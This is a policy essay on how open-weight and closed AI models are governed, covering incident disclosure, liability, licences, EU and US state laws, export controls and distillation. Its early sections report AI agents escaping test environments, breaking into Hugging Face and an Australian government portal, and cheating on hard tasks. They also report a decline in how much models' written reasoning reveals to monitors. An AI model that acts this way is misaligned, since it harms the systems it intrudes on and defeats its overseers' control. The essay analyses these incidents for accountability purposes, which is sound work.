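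On 28 July OpenAI said its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. This may well have been true, since none of the later cases was a breach of that size. But OpenAI still didn't know about several June incidents when it said this. Statements made in the first weeks after an incident are best read as accounts of what the company has found so far.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the list. A company that publishes 19 failures looks worse than one that publishes none, although the second may have searched less. But OpenAI chooses the level of detail, and it didn't name the government website in the hospital case.

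The Medicare case shows what can happen when a victim doesn't notice a breach. On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government statistics portal. The government said no personal information was involved, but the agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI spotted the activity in August and told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It attributed the delay between discovering the activity and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

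OpenAI sent the notice to a government department's generic email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. His government made the breach public about two weeks later, after a technical briefing from OpenAI. The government's inquiry will also examine why Australia's security agencies missed the breach. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but the Australian government might never have found out if OpenAI hadn't told it.

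After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic admitted that its own models had also escaped a test environment. Both companies later conceded that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. They put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that let agents go online, and on tasks so difficult, or even impossible, that the agents tried to cheat. Because these mistakes are so ordinary, other companies have probably made them too.

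OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring of their behaviour. But misbehaviour may become harder to detect. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

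Even a careful outside count depends on which incidents companies choose to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* combines public reports with METR's own tests and two incidents that companies shared anonymously. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover the episodes OpenAI had disclosed. European reports go to the authorities, not the public, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

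### Changes that users aren't told about

A closed lab can also deliberately change its model without telling users. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some responses when users appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected that Anthropic was not informing users, and the company reversed course.

This account comes from Konwinski, a critic who is campaigning for an open research commons. Konwinski doesn't quote the policy, say how many users it affected, or show that anyone who wasn't copying Claude received a worse answer. The word "could" also matters, because a policy that permits degraded answers doesn't prove that Anthropic gave any. If Konwinski describes the policy correctly, Anthropic adopted it and dropped it after criticism, but the account doesn't show that Anthropic secretly damaged researchers' work.

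The underlying complaint is still sound. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to resist distillation, but it could openly refuse a suspicious request or close the account. Silently reducing the quality of answers harms users who are flagged by mistake, and they have no way to appeal. A scientist might publish a wrong result because the monitoring system mistook an experiment for distillation. Someone running a downloaded model doesn't face this risk, because the file stays the same unless they replace it.

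### When a downloaded model causes the harm

If criminals used an open-weight model to break into a hospital, the hospital might notice the attack but probably couldn't identify the model. Even Hugging Face, which knows AI models as well as almost anyone, couldn't identify the model behind the agents that attacked it. OpenAI identified it by matching the stolen credentials with its own files. If the agents had been running on a criminal's own hardware, no company would have had files to match.

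Closed labs sometimes detect misuse by customers. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a state-linked espionage campaign, and it could describe which parts of the operation the model had carried out. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on indirect signals. Tse and colleagues suggest watching altered copies that people post publicly and studying how people abuse similar hosted models. They accept that neither method fully solves the problem.

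Outsiders can test an open-weight model and repair faults in it, even if its developer has gone out of business. Users of a closed model have to wait for the developer to fix it.

But a repair helps only the people who install it. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. The person doing the fine-tuning may not know this has happened, so nobody reports it.

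### Dividing responsibility

Responsibility is disputed even when one company controls everything. After the July breach, the security writer Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under its main computer-crime law. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction under the same law. He also suspected that an identical attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

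Delangue saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be preserved, according to TNW. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Intent is hard to judge in these cases, but the authorities at least know whom to question.

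In discussing open-weight models that others have altered, Tse and colleagues draw on work by the Partnership on AI to distinguish the developer from those who adapt, host and deploy a model. They treat responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled. A reasonable starting point is to hold each party responsible for the harm it could have foreseen and prevented.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
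|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests and the decision to publish | Dangers that worst-case testing would have revealed, and clear warnings about known faults |
| Modifier | Further training and any safeguards it removes | What its changes added or broke, and a fresh round of tests |
| Hosting platform | Listings, download conditions and warnings | Acting on credible reports and recording which model a copy came from |
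| Deployer | The purpose, the users, the filters and the updates | Testing the exact version it uses, monitoring it and telling people it has harmed |

A company that runs a downloaded model for paying customers is a deployer in this sense, though people often call it a host. It has logs and can close accounts, so its duties should be much like those of a closed lab.

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model on nursing notes and unknowingly weakens its refusals. The start-up uploads the model to a hosting platform without retesting it, and a clinic uses it in a chatbot that tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The clinic should be held responsible first, since it gave patients an untested system. The start-up shares the blame because it changed the model and didn't retest it. The original model's developer is at fault if it knew that light fine-tuning could weaken refusals and gave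 no warning. The platform is at fault only if it ignored complaints.

The division of responsibility is much harder to apply when someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards and a criminal uses the result. The two people most at fault may be anonymous or abroad, so victims will turn to the developer and the platform. The developer can reply that toolmakers don't normally answer for their customers' crimes. That is a good defence if the model adds little to what criminals already have, but it weakens as models become more capable, because the developer knew that someone would remove the safeguards and that it couldn't take the model back. Records of an honest worst-case test would then be the developer's best evidence that it acted responsibly.

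Someone who makes a trivial change to a model shouldn't take on all of its developer's duties. The European Union's code of practice treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This protects a small firm that only adjusts a model's tone, but it could leave a gap, because a cheap modification that removes refusals might not formally count as making the model more capable.

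### Why licences don't fill the gap

Many developers of open-weight models try to prevent misuse with licence terms. Meta, for example, told the American government that the Llama 2 terms prohibited specific high-risk uses. Such terms have had little force. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024) reported that no model maker was known to have gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even after clear evidence of misuse.

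*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains some of the legal obstacles. These licences are copyright licences, but it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Even if it does, someone who receives a model under such a licence may have no duty to enforce the terms against the next recipient, and the original developer may be unable to sue that recipient. The restriction therefore gets weaker each time someone passes the model on.

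Licence terms still have some effect on law-abiding companies, which will probably comply to avoid legal trouble. A ban on hacking, for example, may keep such a company from selling a hacking tool. The terms do very little to stop criminals who have already decided to break more serious laws, or foreign armies, as the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models suggests.

But licences can give a platform a reason to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and how staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. Open platforms, like closed labs, can also control what the public learns about their decisions. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of a takedown request. After journalists reported on the research, it restored part of the record and said that the rights holder had made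 the request.

### Platforms and the alliance

Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope are useful places to respond to a faulty open model because so many people download models from them. A platform can put a warning on the model's page, remove a dangerous version or link a copy to its original. If it required an account to download the most capable models, it could also warn the people who had downloaded them. Users would lose some privacy, however, and a determined user could get the file elsewhere.

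Platforms can't rely on uploaders to pass on the right information. According to Tse and colleagues, altered versions of models often reappear without the original's use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the documents published with models don't solve this problem. A platform could require each new version to name its parent model and state which safety tests the modifier repeated, but it would still have to check the answers.

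A central platform makes it easier to respond to incidents, though it is also an attractive target. After the July breach, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models, but an intruder who did so could distribute a corrupted file to everyone who downloaded it.

Some of the work of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched six days after OpenAI's disclosure, is directly relevant to this danger. The alliance's members include Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and SpaceX. Shivam reports that Hugging Face is contributing a safer format for storing models, and that IBM and Red Hat are working on ways to verify that nobody has tampered with a software update. Microsoft is contributing tools in which several agents search for bugs together, and Nvidia is contributing a framework for monitoring and governing agents.

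These tools could help defenders find flaws and distribute repairs safely. They would also be useful for closed models, so they are weaker evidence that openness is safer. They do little to stop people from misusing downloaded models in private. A criminal has no reason to install Nvidia's monitoring framework, and a verified update doesn't help a clinic that never installs it. None of the contributions Shivam describes commits a member to report incidents involving its own models or to compensate people harmed by altered copies.

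## Writing rules for open and closed models

Only a government can compel a developer to test a model or disclose a failure, though Hugging Face can delete a listing and METR can publish a criticism. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had laws on the most capable models. The US government relied mainly on voluntary agreements, although in June it used export controls to force two models offline.

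| Rule | Whom it covers | What developers must disclose | Who checks | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Documentation and a summary of training data; serious incidents above the threshold | European Commission | Fewer duties below the threshold |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each model, serious incidents within 15 days | State officials | Same as closed |
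| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | State officials | Same as closed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | State officials and, from 2028, a yearly outside auditor | Same as closed |
| White House framework | Closed models whose developers volunteer | Nothing to the public | Federal officials | Excluded |

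### Europe's exemption for open-source models

Most rules on advanced AI do not distinguish between public and private weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, names the European Union's AI Act as a notable exception.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that publishes the weights and information about the design under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the documentation or inform those companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, which is sensible because downloading a model doesn't reveal what it was trained on.

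The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Above that level, every provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The exemption also depends on the licence. Kimi K3's terms require large commercial hosts to get Moonshot's agreement, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify at any size.

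The extra duties fit open models badly. A provider can't secure weights it has already published, and it will seldom hear about an incident on someone else's computer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with such models. Testing before release is the one duty that works as well for open weights as for closed ones, so European regulators have the most reason to be strict about it.

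### Three states, one template

In early July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. The law closely follows California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois won't require developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

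All three use the same two thresholds, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report on it and report critical incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk tests.

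Few developers publish their computing totals, but a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. One that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is over the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one. A lab that trains efficiently can therefore build a very capable model that no American state law covers.

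The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy. Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment, and the developer's report is due by the day of release. Giving researchers access mainly to study or evaluate the model doesn't count, so a lab can start with vetted testers before the report is due.

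The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer can argue that a textbook already contains the same dangerous chemistry but can't use a rival's model to make that argument.

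The laws are much weaker on incidents. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the qualifying events mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. OpenAI's agents did nothing close to $1 billion of damage at Hugging Face, which helps explain Tyler Johnston's complaint that the American laws wouldn't cover the episodes OpenAI disclosed. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred. A closed lab with logs may learn this quickly, but an open-weight developer may never find out. The public can also report incidents to the state, which partly makes up for this.

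Fines in the three states are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. A repeat violation costs up to $3 million in New York and Illinois. The EU Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond California and New York, which require a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

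The auditor can read the full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. To protect its secrets, it can insist that the auditor work on its premises or take no notes, which addresses most of the concern about theft.

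But the company still chooses the auditor, and the audit checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. A company that writes a vague framework and follows it could get an excellent report. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that accounting firms will often lack expertise in AI safety, while researchers who have it may lack audit experience or the required independence.

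For open-weight developers, the audit is most useful for the developer column of the disclosure checklist. It could show, for example, whether Meta followed its own framework before publishing a model. But the report would come out once a year, so the weights might already have been public for eleven months.

These laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury, another law firm, reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Illinois already lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own, provided that standard includes independent audits, but no federal rule yet includes them.

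### Washington's voluntary tests

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, and on 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. A week later the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

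In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still became public later that year. All three are Chinese open-weight models, so the American public learned more from its own government about Chinese models than about American ones.

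By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, reports that the centre has stopped publishing research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the centre will gain more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

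CAISI would benefit from more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government forced them offline, but that its results had little effect on the decision. Neither federal officials nor the labs are legally required to act on its findings.

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave security agencies the leading role. They were to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing.

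Axios' *Scoop*, based on people briefed at the White House in August, reports that the resulting framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework also bars its use to restrict open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

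Leaving open models out of the review helps American developers such as Nvidia avoid delays, and Kyle Chan of Brookings reads this as a sign that the administration fears a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But it applies the review to the wrong models, since nobody can later correct mistakes about open-weight ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans on open models but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish weights.

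Extending the voluntary scheme to open developers would have limited reach. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. If only American open developers took part, a 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead over Chinese rivals. That delay seems acceptable for a model with near-frontier hacking ability, but not for a small model.

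### What secrecy does to accountability

The White House decided not to publish the AI model evaluation framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from left and right asked it to reconsider, arguing that secrecy favours the largest labs because smaller and open-source developers mostly missed the preview. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies among those who attended. The exclusion was therefore only partial, but start-ups that didn't attend still can't plan for the rules because they haven't read them.

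A developer who knew the test questions could prepare a model to give misleading results, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts this but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. A columnist at Semafor suspects the government has little to hide yet because nobody has worked out how to test these models properly. If so, publication would let outside experts help.

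If a company launches a model three weeks late after a federal review, the public can't tell whether testers found a dangerous ability, the review was slow, or somebody in the White House dislikes the company. The last explanation is plausible, since in April the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher days after he began leading CAISI, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Secrecy could just as easily hide a favour. The company can also advertise that the government reviewed its model, although customers don't know what the review required.

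The government could fix much of this without publishing any test questions. It could release the procedure, the names of the models it reviewed, the length of each review and whether it asked for changes. Britain's AISI has shown that outside testers can make at least some findings public. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

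A later agreement is more open about its terms but has no penalties. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These audits would start a year before the Illinois ones and would also cover Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, so they are worth watching despite the vague terms.

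### The order that switched off two models

The government's strongest action in 2026 came outside all these arrangements. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

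An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a hosted model as an export. On 26 June Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos again, and Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

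The revocation worked, but it is uncomfortable for both sides. Within hours, a government worried about a jailbreak had cut off everyone who might exploit it, along with every hospital and start-up using the models, on the basis of an unpublished letter. A published procedure with a deadline for review would keep most of the benefit and make the power to revoke access harder to abuse.

No such letter could have recalled Kimi K3 after 27 July. The Biden administration had accepted this limit in January 2025, when it introduced export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but excluded published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. It also excluded closed models that took less computing power to train than the largest published one, so each larger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models. Chris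 McGuire, a former official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, said in June that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing those controls.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since a lab needs them to train a model before it can publish the weights. American hosting companies are another. Officials have considered requiring these companies to guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches. They have also considered restricting the Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table".

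Liability for hosts could protect American customers from faults in the models, but it would do very little to protect the public from criminals, who can download the models and run them themselves. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites evidence of such faults from the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. According to the same report, though, there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

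China may restrict these models before the United States does. On 16 October its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI and, with immediate effect, required companies to register certain technology transfers, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold.

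Beijing's draft would restrict the transfer of weights, but the ministry said access to certain services through APIs and apps would stay outside the controls. This is the reverse of what Commerce did to Anthropic. The registration rules cover sales and licences to foreign parties but don't specify how they apply to a licence offered to the whole world, so it is unclear whether publishing a model would count as an export. If the final rules treat it as one, Chinese labs will have a strong reason to keep their best models closed.

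### Is distillation theft?

American officials also want to act against Chinese models because of how some labs allegedly built them. According to the Manhattan Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer calls it a form of intellectual property theft.

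The public dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable was generally available for about 18 days before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, first from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, which can improve a model a good deal, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them. Officials may have unpublished evidence, and Moonshot may have copied older Claude models for longer.

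Using false accounts to collect a model's answers clearly breaks the provider's terms, but it is less clear that it is theft. The closed labs trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, so a rule that treats learning from someone's text as stealing could also apply to them. A better objection is that distillation lets a rival avoid much of the cost of research, which weakens the incentive to fund it.

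How governments respond to distillation matters more to open developers than what it is called. Advocates told Axios that treating it as theft could lead to restrictions on open-weight models, including those that weren't made by copying. Distillation is hard to prove because many models train on text from other models, sometimes because that text was collected from the web. If the government punished everyone who used a suspected model, it would also punish a small business that had downloaded K3 in good faith. Penalties on the company that ran the false accounts would be fairer, though harder to enforce in China.

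### What the companies want

Anthropic wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. OpenAI describes open source as a way to democratise access but wants it within a "national framework". OpenAI has not explained how the framework would work, beyond saying that the government should evaluate models quickly and get the strongest ones to cyber defenders. It has also lobbied for a better-funded CAISI.

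Anthropic and OpenAI differ more clearly in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results, and would let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a rival version without these provisions.

In October, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed much stricter rules: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and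 government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. One way to test the charge is to ask who would pay for each rule.

| Rule | Cost to a large closed lab | Cost to a developer of open weights |
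|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits above $500 million in revenue | The full cost, but small beside its revenue | None unless it is that large |
| Tests that can block a release | Delay; after a failure, it can add filters or admit fewer customers | Delay; after a failure, it may be unable to publish |
| Liability for hosts of Chinese models | None, and fewer cheap competitors | Chinese developers lose American hosts |

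The charge is weak against the state laws and the Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, and most start-ups and universities pay nothing. Fixed costs do give rich companies a minor advantage over one that has just reached $500 million in revenue.

The objection that rules favor closed labs is stronger against tests that can block a release. A closed lab has more ways to pass, even if the testers are completely fair, so it benefits from a high standard even when its support for that standard is sincere. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by publishing the standard in advance and paying for small developers' tests.

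Closed labs would be the clearest beneficiaries of restrictions on companies that host Chinese models. Amodei has said that stopping American businesses from using these models wouldn't reduce the danger, so it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of asking for this particular protection. Open-model companies lobby for their interests too. For example, the exemption for open models spares Nvidia a review of its own releases.

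### A trade for older models

The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that Congress grant this protection only to labs that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

This reverses the usual pattern, in which closed labs ask for rules that burden open developers. The labs would get something they want and give up some revenue from older models. Companies that now depend on Chinese weights could plan to switch, and competition among hosts would keep prices low.

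Timing is difficult because Chinese open models are only months behind the closed frontier. A lab that published a year-old model would probably be offering something worse than the current Chinese one. To compete, it would have to publish within a few months, when the model was still valuable and defenders had had little time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the zone where a model is both good enough and safe enough is narrow, but believes it exists.

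A release schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, because companies would plan around the promised date and a failed test would disappoint all of them. The deal would be safer if a lab could meet its obligation with a reduced version, such as one trained on filtered biological data, and if it kept its antitrust protection when independent testers blocked a release. That protection also needs limits, because companies allowed to share information about stolen models could end up discussing prices.

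### Two labs under three rules

In this invented example, an American lab earns $20 billion a year and has trained a closed model with 5 × 10^26 operations. A Chinese lab earns $300 million a year and publishes a model under the MIT licence. The Chinese model has 2.2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token, and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Both models are very good at hacking.

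| Rule | American closed lab | Chinese open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties for systemic risk | The same, because the model is too large for the exemption |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, reports, incident notices and yearly audits | Nothing, because the model is below 10^26 operations |
| White House framework | Up to 30 days of government access, if it volunteers | Nothing, because the model is open and the lab is unlikely to volunteer |

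The American lab faces all three rules, though it can decline the third. Only the EU Act covers the Chinese lab, and European officials might struggle to make it comply. They could fine it or restrict the model in Europe, but people elsewhere would keep their copies. CAISI could test the Chinese model's weights after publication. It might find the same hacking abilities that federal officials had examined in the American model weeks before launch.

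If the Chinese lab's next model takes ten times as much computing power, it will cross the Illinois threshold. The lab will have to file a basic report and give notice of critical incidents, but it won't need a safety framework or audit because its revenue is below $500 million. If it ignores these duties, the Illinois attorney general will have to pursue a company in China for a penalty of at most $1 million.

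The draft Chinese controls would affect the lab sooner. Its current model has more than two trillion parameters. If Beijing adopts that threshold and treats publication as an export, the lab will need a licence before it uploads a model that size, and Illinois and the White House will have no say in the decision.
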